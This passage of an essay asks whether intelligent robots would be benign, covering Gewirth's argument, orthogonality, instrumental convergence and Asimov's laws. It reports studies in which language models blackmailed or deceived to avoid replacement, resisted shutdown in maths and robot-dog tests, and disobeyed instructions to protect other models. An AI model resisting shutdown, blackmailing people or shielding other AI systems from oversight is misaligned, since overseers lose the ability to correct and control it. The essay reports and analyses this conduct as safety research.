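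- If something ought to be the case, it also ought to be possible.
- Somebody is interfering with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not possible.
- Whoever is an agent is one essentially, and so counts as an agent from everybody's standpoint.

They defined an agent's right to something as an obligation that nobody interfere with the agent's having it.

Isabelle confirmed that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. In the weaker version, each agent must claim a right to its own freedom and well-being. In the stronger one, each agent must accept that every agent has that right. A standard laptop can check the whole proof in under a second. A companion program, Nitpick, found a situation with one individual and two possible worlds in which all the assumptions are true, so they don't contradict each other.

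The work also exposed premises that Gewirth had relied on but not stated. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, list the accounts of goodness and interference, and a change to Kant's rule that "ought" implies "can", because the argument needed "ought implies ought to can". They call these issues minor and say they aimed to demonstrate a method, not to defend Gewirth.

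At least one of the issues looks more than minor. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) summarizes the proof and labels only step 1 a premise and all the later steps "derived". But the derivation depends on the added assumption that links what is necessarily good for an agent to what ought to be the case. This assumption is very close to the disputed move from needing something to having a right to it. It also covers every agent's goods from the start, so the move from my right to yours needs no further argument. Anyone who rejected these moves in Gewirth's prose can reject the assumption instead.

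The assumption also implies that every possible state of affairs is good for every individual. In this logic, nothing can be obligatory on a condition that never holds, and the two logicians define "necessarily good" so that it holds either in all circumstances or in none. The condition must therefore always hold. The steps that establish the robot's right to freedom and well-being then also establish its right to be without them. Nitpick could still find the assumptions consistent because this logic allows obligations to conflict. The lines of the published proof that establish the right also never use Gewirth's starting point, the premise that the individual acts for a purpose.

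None of this shows that Gewirth was wrong, and a narrower assumption might remove the oddity. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe theirs as the weakest they had found so far. A checked proof shows that anyone who accepts the assumptions must accept the conclusion, but a robot, like a philosopher, can avoid the conclusion by rejecting an assumption.

### Can intelligence go with any goal?

Even a flawless proof of a moral principle might not stop the robot from violating it. The robot would contradict itself by flooding a village for the sake of the canal, but it could still do so. Kornai's comparison with squaring the circle fails here, because no machine can square the circle, whatever it believes. The proof restrains the robot only if it wants to be consistent more than it wants the canal.

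David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that it works out how to satisfy the passions. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a related claim about machines, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version and mentions Kornai's use of Gewirth as one reason the thesis needed defending. By intelligence he means only effectiveness at achieving goals. His version excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid, and goals too complicated for the agent to keep track of.

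Armstrong argues partly from design. In one standard picture of a rational agent, a planning system picks the action whose predicted results score highest on some measure, and an engineer can change the measure without changing the planner. Not all machines work this way, so he adds an argument about an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that only answers questions about what would happen. Its owner could connect it to a simpler agent with any goal. The canal robot could ask which route would be finished soonest, and the oracle's answer would be just as accurate if that route ran through the village. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis would have to say that nobody could ever build such an oracle.

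Armstrong also considers a person with a gun to their head, who may pursue almost any goal the gunman sets without becoming less intelligent. A designer could combine both roles in one machine, with a simple part that checks progress towards the goal and punishes an intelligent part that dreads punishment. And if intelligent machines did tend to converge on morality, a designer with immoral goals would have a strong reason to prevent it. The convergence would be reliable only if it could withstand all such attempts.

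Armstrong concedes that these arguments don't prove the thesis for machines people could build, though they make it more likely. He leaves aside the dispute over whether there are moral facts, and doesn't identify a faulty step in Gewirth's argument. The thesis undermines the presumption that a robot is benign because it is clever, but it concerns only what is possible, so it can't be used to estimate how common dangerous robots would be.

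Kornai replies that Gewirth's argument, if free of error, would "trump" the thesis for any machine able to understand it. This again assumes that understanding an argument is enough to make a machine act on it. Armstrong notes that a machine could have even a logically impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic, and would simply fail to achieve it. A robot with the goal of building a canal through an inhabited village might succeed, since that goal is possible. Kornai also points out that intelligence and goals aren't completely unrelated in people, since crime and IQ are negatively correlated. This is weak evidence about robots, because the people in such studies also differ in income and schooling, and nearly all of them have human emotions.

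Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, tries to close the gap between understanding and acting by changing what counts as an action. On his account, behaviour is an action only if it can be explained by coherent reasons that the agent gives for it. Someone who lies because it is convenient has incoherent reasons, because if everybody did so, nobody would believe the lies and lying would stop working. Unethical behaviour is therefore not action, and a truly autonomous machine is ethical by definition. But if the robot floods the villagers, Hooker can say that it wasn't acting autonomously at the time, much as a person who hiccups isn't acting. The villagers' safety still depends on how often the robot lapses, which can't be determined from his definition.

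Some evidence from existing systems also counts against relying on reasoning alone. *Precautionary reasoning and AI survival strategies*, an April 2026 conference abstract, describes tests in which language models acted as agents in simulated companies. Some models resorted to blackmail and deception when their goals were threatened or they were about to be replaced. Testers found similar patterns in 16 models, across all the developers tested. Gewirth's defenders can fairly answer that none of these models is an ideal reasoner and that the companies were fictional. But the models that used blackmail reasoned well enough to see that it would serve their ends, and this did not lead them to respect the person they blackmailed.

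### Reasons and feelings

A different objection is that a robot without feelings can't have moral reasons. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines beings that behave exactly like moral people but feel nothing. They could give to charity and protect the vulnerable, but Véliz argues that they still wouldn't be moral agents, because one can't understand what it means to hurt somebody without having felt pain. A robot may offer to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, but the stranger's aching arms only trigger an instruction and don't give the robot a reason to help. In her view, a being that feels nothing can't value anything and therefore can't act for moral reasons.

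Véliz calls this a Humean position because she agrees with Hume that belief alone doesn't motivate moral action. Her evidence is that psychopaths have normal and sometimes high intelligence and can report what other people consider wrong, but feel no guilt and have no moral convictions of their own. This is better evidence that reasoning is not enough for morality than that feeling is necessary for it, because psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain. Véliz answers that feeling is necessary but not sufficient, and that psychopaths may feel less than others do. She cites research in which the more callous psychopaths tended to tolerate more pain.

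Gewirth has a partial answer to the Humean objection, because his argument starts from an agent that already has motives. The robot wants to dig its canal, and therefore wants the freedom to dig it. Gewirth then needs only to show that consistency requires the robot to extend that concern to others' freedom. But Véliz would deny that a robot without feelings wants anything in the relevant sense, and Hume's followers would ask why the robot should care about consistency.

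Hooker had already argued that agency requires no feelings. He imagines a household robot that stops washing the dishes and, when asked why, explains that it has rust in its joints and its mechanic told it to stay away from water. He thinks that if its owner can routinely talk to it like this, the owner can reasonably treat it as an agent. Véliz's claim that one can't persuade an algorithm with reasons, only programme it, has also become harder to defend, because people now change what language models do by giving them reasons in ordinary sentences. She could reply that the model still doesn't feel the force of those reasons, and talking to it wouldn't settle whether it does.

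Much of this dispute is about responsibility. One of Véliz's main worries is that designers will escape blame if people treat algorithms as moral agents. But a family living with a robot needs to know how it will behave, and she accepts that a being without feelings could behave well. Her more relevant point for safety is that such a robot would be following a substitute for morality. A programmer might tell it not to make people cry, but that rule fails when a child needs a vaccination. The programmer can add an exception, but the robot will sooner or later meet a case nobody thought of. This is a reason to doubt that a robot without feelings would stay benign in unfamiliar situations, though people with ordinary feelings also make serious mistakes in them.

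### Putting reason in charge

After ChatGPT made AI safety a public concern, Kornai returned to the subject with two colleagues in *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori 2023). Most developers try to make AI safe by alignment, which means training it to act on human values. Kornai and his colleagues object that people don't agree on what those values are, and that a machine gets better at escaping outside constraints as it becomes more capable. They want safety to depend on the machine's ability to reason, which grows stronger as the machine improves. If they are right, developers would not have to trade capability for safety, because a more rational machine would be both more capable and safer.

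This works only if reason controls the rest of the machine, and the three researchers don't claim to know how to arrange that. They expect an advanced system to combine a part that reasons in discrete logical steps with learned parts that push it towards goals, and they call the question of which part should control the other "Hume's problem". Humans show both arrangements. People can't kill themselves by holding their breath, because a reflex takes over, but some volunteer for dangerous missions on principle.

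They plan to test different designs in a sandbox, a closed environment where the machine can only prove theorems. The tasks would progress from understanding formulas to word problems, then classical theorems, and finally moral reasoning. They also suggest giving the machine something like pain by connecting it to signals such as abnormal voltage or memory errors, though Véliz would presumably want to know whether the machine felt any of this.

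They acknowledge that much of the proposal is still a research plan. It has a further limitation for robots, since the sandbox is safe precisely because the machine has no body. An experiment there might show that a system can derive Gewirth's principle and even apply it to problems on paper, but not that the same system would stop digging when it reached the farmer's house.

### Robots that don't recognise people, or don't mind contradiction

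Kornai's 2014 paper discusses what could go wrong even if the proof succeeded. One difficulty is that the principle protects only agents, and a robot may not see people as agents. People have often refused to recognise each other as agents, and have long declared enemies subhuman to deny them rights. They are also unsure which animals count as agents. Few people hesitate to poison termites, and a far more intelligent robot might see human beings roughly as we see termites.

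Kornai suggests building the ability to recognise agents so deeply into a robot that the robot couldn't remove it, or proving that any rational agent must have this ability, though he admits he doesn't know how such a proof would go. He also suggests that humanity should treat its own members better, since a higher intelligence has little reason to look favourably on a species that lets them starve. The formal proof seems to need no separate argument for recognition, because it assumes that agents are essentially agents. It follows that a being that counts as an agent from its own standpoint counts as one from everybody else's. But this assumption doesn't make a robot's cameras and software any better at telling a person from a scarecrow.

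The Gewirthian approach in *Precautionary reasoning and AI survival strategies* offers a more practical rule. If it is unclear whether something is an agent, one should treat it as an agent unless that creates a greater risk of harm to another agent. The abstract applies this rule to how people should treat AI, but a robot could also apply it to people. It would then spare anyone who appeared to have purposes. However, the rule would not help if the robot were wrongly certain that people are not agents.

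A robot might also recognise the farmer, follow the proof, and flood him anyway. People live with contradictions all the time. Kornai's example is someone who eats cheesecake while thinking "I know I shouldn't". The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point about arguments in general, that a person who doesn't mind being called irrational can happily keep his old beliefs. Kornai thinks it very unlikely that engineers can build machines that never have conflicting drives. He notes that engineers know how to design systems that keep working despite inconsistent data, but have done little work on systems whose own processes have inconsistent goals.

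He hopes that more intelligent machines, being more firmly bound by the argument, would restrain the others. He would like a theorem showing that any system of logic that can prove more than the one containing Gewirth's argument must also prove that argument. He believes this would give machines that respected the principle an evolutionary advantage over those that didn't. Nobody has proved such a theorem, and it is doubtful that it would give them that advantage. Proving more theorems helps in mathematics, but a machine could win a fight over land or electricity without that ability.

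Kornai worries that an advanced machine might also get less scrupulous agents to do what its principles forbid. He compares such agents to Attila the Hun, who was intelligent and purposeful but would have had trouble following Gewirth. The canal robot, for example, could hand the last stretch to simple digging machines that can't tell a house from a hill. Kornai answers that the principle forbids this too, since anyone who contributes to a violation shares the responsibility. People accept that in theory but still use firing squads so that no soldier has to think of himself as the killer. Kornai concludes that releasing such a machine would be no less risky than raising another human being, which is a much weaker assurance than the impossibility of squaring the circle.

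### What the principle would protect

If somebody repaired the proof and built a robot that recognised people, accepted the argument and always acted on it, each competent adult would be much safer. The robot couldn't drown the farmer for the sake of its canal, and Kornai insists that no higher purpose could justify an exception.

The robot would still have to make difficult judgments between conflicting rights. If thousands of people needed the canal for drinking water, their well-being would count too. The robot would also have to learn what people need, because it couldn't infer this from its own needs. A robot that can restore itself from a backup might not see at once why death matters so much to a person. Kornai and colleagues themselves doubt that strong protections against murder would be central for beings that can restart.

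The principle might not cover some people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prospective agent as someone who acts now or can be expected to act in the future. That includes a healthy baby, but not clearly a grandmother with advanced dementia who will never again act for a purpose.

The principle would also give the robot rights against its owners. Hooker holds that it would be unethical to throw away an autonomous household robot because one wanted a new one, or to lock it in a closet during a holiday if it had been behaving properly. He allows minimal force to prevent unethical behaviour, and his reasoning does not limit that permission to humans. A robot might therefore hold down a person who was about to switch it off, and believe it was respecting everyone's rights. *Precautionary reasoning and AI survival strategies* starts from the same principle but argues that present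 AI systems lack full moral standing, and that people may shut one down when it threatens human safety and no milder measure is enough. That conclusion would be harder to defend for a robot that was an agent in Gewirth's sense.

The proof would rule out some of the worst outcomes for the species. Kornai mentions a machine that decides, on its own moral grounds, to kill everyone except one "Noah" family and start again. The species would survive, but Gewirth's principle forbids this because it would violate the rights of nearly everyone alive.

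Slower harms are different because the rights belong to individual agents, not to humanity as a whole. Kornai says his bound doesn't require machines to work for humanity's benefit or preserve human values. A robot could respect each person it dealt with and still leave the species worse off. Ten million robots would do this if they got their owners antibiotics for every cold. A robot might also persuade people, honestly and without pressure, to stop having children. Gewirth's argument starts with an agent who is already acting, so it is unclear whether it gives any rights to people who may never exist.

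## Would a robot without evolved drives have any reason to harm us?

Natural selection shaped greed, resentment and the wish to rule in animals that competed for food, mates and rank. Robots don't share that history, because engineers build them to do a job. A robot may therefore have no motive to hurt anyone, even if its intelligence doesn't make it good.

### The case from natural selection

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal itself must come from elsewhere. Tyrants and serial killers got their goals from brain circuits that evolution shaped in one species of primate. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), Pinker compared the fear of clever machines to a fear that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down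 and seize our cattle. A designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case with evidence from other animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Among orangutans, too, it is the males who sometimes fight. The sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so the fighting must have another cause, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

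This is a convincing answer to the Terminator films, because nobody has shown that a machine starts to want power once it is intelligent enough. But Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom used to argue for more worry. The separation gives no reason to expect a robot's goals to be harmless. The elephant example is also less reassuring than it seems, since a peaceful herd with no interest in ruling anyone can trample a farmer's crop on its way to water.

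### Goals that serve other goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine could arrive at something like a survival drive by reasoning alone, and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. Suppose the household robot's only final goal is for the grandmother's plants to thrive. It can't water them while it is switched off, and it will stop trying if somebody reprograms it to care about carpets instead. More water, electricity and shelf space would help. The robot therefore has a reason to stay on, keep its goal and hold on to resources. It would have much the same reasons if its goal were to dig canals or collect stamps.

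Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence, and he added better thinking and better technology to the list of things that nearly any agent would find useful. A robot could pursue these things without hostility and still come into conflict with people, who switch robots off, reprogram them, and need water and electricity themselves. Gallow reports in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom went on to suggest, with hedges, that the "default outcome" of building a superintelligent machine is existential catastrophe.

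In 2015, Pinker asked why a robot would want to disable its safeguards. Doing so could be an instrumental goal, because a safeguard may stop the robot from getting what it wants. His better reply, in 2018, was that the disaster stories need a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains yet stupid enough to misread a simple request, when weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means are both part of intelligence. This is a good argument against the literal-minded machines in Wiener's examples, but it doesn't apply to a robot that understands what the family wants and wants something else.

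Pinker also expected slow progress, with people "wielding the screwdriver at every stage", and in 2018 he knew of no project to build a machine with general intelligence. Several large companies now say they are building one.

Other critics replied that the drives depend on the design. Özkural (2014) argued in *Godseed* that they arise when a fully autonomous agent has open-ended, selfish goals, and that engineers can avoid them by giving machines limited goals or less autonomy. Gallow's example is a machine that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for it to hoard resources or invent new technology first, because that would delay the milk. Most household chores are like this. The reply is less helpful for a volitional robot, because nobody can guarantee that it will set itself limited goals. Even a machine with a limited goal, such as fetching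 milk, has some reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes.

### Counting the goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They described the world as a set of states that an agent can move between, and a goal as a score for each state.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to a switch that turns it off for good. The right path leads to a hall, from which the robot can go to a greenhouse, a workshop or a library and stay there. The robot cares only about where it ends up and never ranks two outcomes equally, so there are 24 ways it could rank the four outcomes.

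| The robot's favourite outcome | Number of rankings | Path it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | Left |
| Greenhouse | 6 | Right |
| Workshop | 6 | Right |
| Library | 6 | Right |

Eighteen of the 24 rankings favour staying on, although none of them includes a wish to survive. Swapping "off" with "greenhouse" in any ranking that puts "off" first produces a ranking that favours staying on. Swapping "off" with "workshop" or "library" does the same, so each ranking that favours switching off has three counterparts that favour staying on. If the hall led to a thousand rooms, a thousand out of every 1,001 rankings would favour staying on.

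The theorem extends this to more complicated worlds. If one path offers the same options as another, apart from a relabelling of the states, and some extra ones, then the path with more options is better under at least half of the ways of shuffling any goal's scores, leaving out ties. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a given state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If every score is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2 and the hall has 3/4, because from the hall the robot can pick the best of three rooms.

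The result also depends on how far ahead the robot looks. A robot that cared only about its next step would be equally likely to go either way, since each path offers one next step. For a robot that maximises its average score over the long run, the result applies to most situations in which a robot that is switched off stays off. In the video game Pac-Man, most possible scoring systems would make it best to avoid the ghosts at first, even though most of them look nothing like the real one.

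Turner and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that trained systems, even superhuman ones, rarely act optimally, that designers try to choose good goals, and that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power takes power from other agents.

### What "most goals" leaves out

A robot acts on the goal it has, not on shuffled versions of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, therefore argues that the count is little evidence of what any particular robot will do. He also shows that the count is easy to reverse. He replaces the off switch with a "Dreamland" that the robot can never leave, where it can settle into any of ten states, each a slightly different way of counting sheep. With three rooms on the right and ten dreams on the left, ten out of every 13 rankings favour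 Dreamland. If this predicts what robots will do, engineers have an easy way to retire them. But counting outcomes is a poor guide to behaviour if a sensible robot would treat all ten dreams as much the same.

A defender could answer that the rooms, unlike the dreams, differ in ways that matter. That seems right, but it assumes something about what robots care about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

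Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect the count of possible goals to training. They assumed that training settles an agent's goal only for situations it has already met, and that every way of extending the goal to new situations is equally likely. They could then construct new situations in which most of the possible goals would give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that learning doesn't work like this. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't wonder whether to steal an unattended albino snake. Today's language models also carry lessons over to new cases, though imperfectly. Treating every extension as equally likely is therefore too pessimistic, but a robot may still carry over the wrong lesson.

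Gallow starts from the assumption most favourable to Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent's desires are picked at random, and still finds only three weak tendencies. The agent is somewhat more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its desires and that give it more options later. He finds no general tendency to survive, gather resources or improve its own thinking. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the second tendency, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

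Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. He says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

Thorstad doubts that a wish for some power would lead to catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues similarly that evolved agents have no single overriding goal and that a truly intelligent machine would have to be equally flexible. But having several goals protects people only if some of them concern people.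 A robot that cares about plants, canals and stamps has no more reason to spare the farmer than one that cares about canals alone. Oddly, this reassurance also depends on robots being like evolved creatures, while Pinker's depended on their being different.

Some defenders of instrumental convergence now claim less for it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that one can work out the direction of a machine's incentive without guessing how goals are distributed, but concedes that without knowing the incentive's size one has "an incentive, not a prediction". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that power is useful for most goals in a fairly general setting, but also that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a robot with money and no arms is more powerful than one with arms and no money for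 some purposes and less powerful for others. Instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would serve almost any purpose.

Instrumental goals could therefore give a household robot a motive to harm people, though the strength of that motive is unknown. This does not justify predicting a disaster, but it does refute the claim that a robot without evolved drives could have no reason to harm anyone.

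### Robots that do evolve

The argument from natural selection also assumes that people will go on designing robots directly. *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) describes systems in which robots reproduce. Each robot has a digital specification that works like DNA. A computer mixes the specifications of two successful robots, or randomly alters one, and machines print and assemble the offspring. Laboratories in Cambridge and Bristol have built partly automated versions. Evolving robots could adapt to places people can't easily reach, such as mines, nuclear plants or other planets.

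Eiben and colleagues distinguish three dangers:

- Robots might multiply until they used up local resources, as locusts do.
- Selection for a task might favour harmful ways of doing it, such as dismantling houses for the stone.
- Robots might become so much more capable than people that they ended up arranging our lives for us, as parents do for a child.

Only the last would require much intelligence. Ants and wasps achieve a lot by cooperating, and a swarm of robots with animal-level minds could do serious damage.

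Engineers could limit reproduction to one supervised centre and test each new robot there. They could also give the first generation a lasting reluctance to reproduce elsewhere, but mutation can remove that reluctance as easily as it can alter a physical part. Robots that escaped the limits would leave more descendants than those that obeyed them. Selection could then produce the kind of survival instinct that Zador and LeCun said machines lack, without anyone intending it. The technology barely exists so far, and people can avoid most of this hazard by not letting robots breed unsupervised.

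### What happens when somebody tries to switch one off

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has tested whether current language models resist being switched off. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to request and solve a series of simple maths problems, one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and went on answering.

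Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials in the basic version of the test. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message told it to comply even if its task was unfinished, and fell to 2% only when the message added that this instruction took priority over any other.

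Surprisingly, the models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives before the user writes anything. At worst, a model resisted shutdown in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* identifies it as Grok 4, whose rate had risen from 93%. The instruction's placement probably explains why this figure is so much higher than the ones above.

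Palisade Research then gave a language model control of a robot dog and told it to patrol a room containing a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". The model could see through the dog's camera. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that after seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

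The ten trials show that the behaviour can occur in a machine with a body, without anyone first giving it an instinct, but they are too few to establish how often it does. A standard 95% interval for the physical robot dog runs from about 7% to 65%, which easily includes the simulated result.

### Survival, or an unfinished task?

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the maths experiment had confused the models. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a version in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to collect several problems and submit all the answers at the end, so obeying the shutdown meant failing the task. The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only paused to save its work. They ran about 1,000 trials of each version.

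| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The bottom two rows are the most informative. A machine that wanted to survive should have resisted hardest when it faced replacement, and after the maths as well as during it. In its written reasoning, Gemini kept returning to its unfinished task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, given the clearer instructions, also complied in all 500 trials each. The researchers concluded that the resistance was more likely an accident caused by ambiguous instructions than a model pursuing its own agenda, though they don't rule out a mild preference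 for survival.

A participant in a one-week research project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, repeated the comparison with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions, compared with the 23% Palisade found. It never resisted in another 100 runs with wording based on DeepMind's.

These results are encouraging but limited. Palisade's own clarified wording worked less well than DeepMind's, so a family would need to know which wording to use. Even with no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. If people switched off ten million robots once a day, that rate would mean 30,000 refusals daily. In a third of the trials in which Gemini failed to comply, its output included speculation that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. That share was 89% among the smaller number of failures after an advance warning. Gemini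 might behave differently if it treated the threat as real.

DeepMind's explanation also fits the theory of instrumental goals better than it may seem to. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, without assuming a survival instinct, that a machine with an unfinished task would have a reason to stay on until it finished. Schlatter and colleagues also name incomplete tasks as the cause in their paper's title. In the discussion below DeepMind's post, one of the researchers distinguished a narrow version of instrumental convergence, in which shutdown would prevent the task at hand, from a general tendency to self-preservation acquired in training. He thought the narrow version and ordinary instruction-following explained everything. A critic replied that this is the same reasoning, and that a more capable model would notice that it applies to many more tasks.

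This experiment did not test the critic's forecast, but on the existing evidence both sides can be right. Pinker, Zador and LeCun were right that machines don't need an urge to survive, but some machines resisted shutdown without one. If a robot's task comes from its owner, a clear order of priorities may be enough to prevent such resistance. A robot that took up gardening on its own has a purpose that didn't come from instructions, and it may never consider the task finished.

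Thorstad warns against drawing large conclusions. Nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, most of the remaining trouble came from one model out of thirteen, and clearer instructions removed much of it. One can't infer from such results that a machine would resist shutdown to continue something catastrophic, or from DeepMind's results that it wouldn't.

### Machines that protect other machines

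The results of a 2026 study are harder to explain by unfinished tasks. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would lead to the shutdown of another model. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that all seven, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, disobeyed their instructions in order to protect the other model. DeepMind researchers had found that self-preserving sabotage almost vanished when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. But Dawn Song, who led the California study, told Fortune in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that her team's prompts contained no such language.

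Saving another model did not help these models finish their own work, so the simplest explanation, that they did it as a means to that end, fails. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned the human habit of protecting others from human-written texts, or that they may have a general aversion to harming other agents. They also mention "AI solidarity". We can't tell from the evidence which explanation is right, and the scenarios were artificial.

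If the first suggestion is right, it weakens the argument from natural selection in a way Pinker didn't consider, because a machine that never evolved can still learn the habits of evolved creatures from their writing. The habit here was rather kind, but people would find it dangerous in a robot whose job was to report faults in other robots.

### Reasons to keep the peace

A robot that cares mainly about its own projects may still gain more from peace than from conflict. But Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law encourages conflict. A robot is its owner's property, and if its goals overlap by only 40% with those of the company that owns it, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. Because the robot can foresee this, it has a reason to resist, and the company, which can foresee the resistance, has a reason to act first.

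Game theorists call such a situation a prisoner's dilemma. With made-up numbers, each side's payoff might look like this:

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays one point more. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

Threatening the robot with punishment wouldn't help much, because it already expects to be switched off. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would work, since people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as machines grew more capable. They propose the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. The canal robot could then buy a strip of the farmer's field instead of flooding it, and pay him the next year to maintain the banks.

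If trade like this raises the value of mutual peace from 3 to 5, while attacking a peaceful partner is still worth 4, each side does best to keep the peace as long as the other does. A side that expects to be attacked still does better to attack, so in this example each side also has to trust the other not to start. A treaty wouldn't provide that trust, because the victims of a successful attack wouldn't be around to enforce it in court. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on the accumulated value of many small bargains that courts can enforce.

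People would need something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein argue that they might have it even if robots became better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a robot can dig 100 metres of canal or paint ten gates, while a person can dig one metre or paint one gate. The robot gives up ten metres of digging for every gate it paints, so it gains if a person paints a gate in exchange for less than ten metres of canal. The person could dig only one metre in that hour, so both can gain from the trade.

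This arithmetic shows that trading with people is better than having nothing to do with them, but not that it is better than taking what they have. The farmer's field might be worth more to the robot than all the gates he could ever paint. The robot is deterred from seizing it because the farmer, his neighbours and the police can resist and punish the theft. A robot far more powerful than all of them could ignore the courts, win easily and lose almost nothing when the trade ended. It would also be close to having the absolute power that, on Tarsney's analysis, makes instrumental goals most predictive.

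An ordinary household robot is far from that position, and it would have good reasons to pay for what it needs. But its good behaviour would depend on the balance of power, and a robot that is peaceful only as long as harming people would leave it worse off is not benign. Trade would also protect some people better than others. The grandmother has nothing to sell, so her safety would depend on other people being willing and able to enforce the law for her.

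## Can built-in rules protect both each person and the species?

If a robot behaves well only because people can resist it, the grandmother has little protection, because she can't resist it. An engineer could instead build in a rule against harming her, which would hold however weak she was and whatever the robot wanted. Science fiction writers explored this idea and many of its problems long before anyone could build such a robot.

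### What Asimov's laws protect

Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the 1942 story "Runaround". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must also obey people unless that would break the First Law, and protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Asimov later added a Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm.

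| Law | What it protects | What outranks it |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroth | Humanity as a whole | Nothing |
| First | Each person | The Zeroth Law |
| Second | People's authority over robots | The Zeroth and First Laws |
| Third | The robot | All the others |

The original three laws protect the species only by protecting its members one at a time. If ten million robots got their owners antibiotics for every cold, resistant bacteria would spread, but the laws would not stop the robots because no single owner would come to much harm. The Zeroth Law covers that case, but it also allows a robot to harm a person if humanity would otherwise suffer.

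Asimov used the laws mainly to show how they could go wrong. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury is ordered to fetch fuel from a pool that is dangerous to robots. The order makes it approach and the Third Law makes it retreat, so it runs in circles until a man deliberately puts himself in danger. The First Law then outweighs both, and the robot rescues him.

### Three words that need a definition

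Asimov's laws are short because they don't define their difficult terms. Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, describe three difficulties that any programmed code of conduct would share with the First Law.

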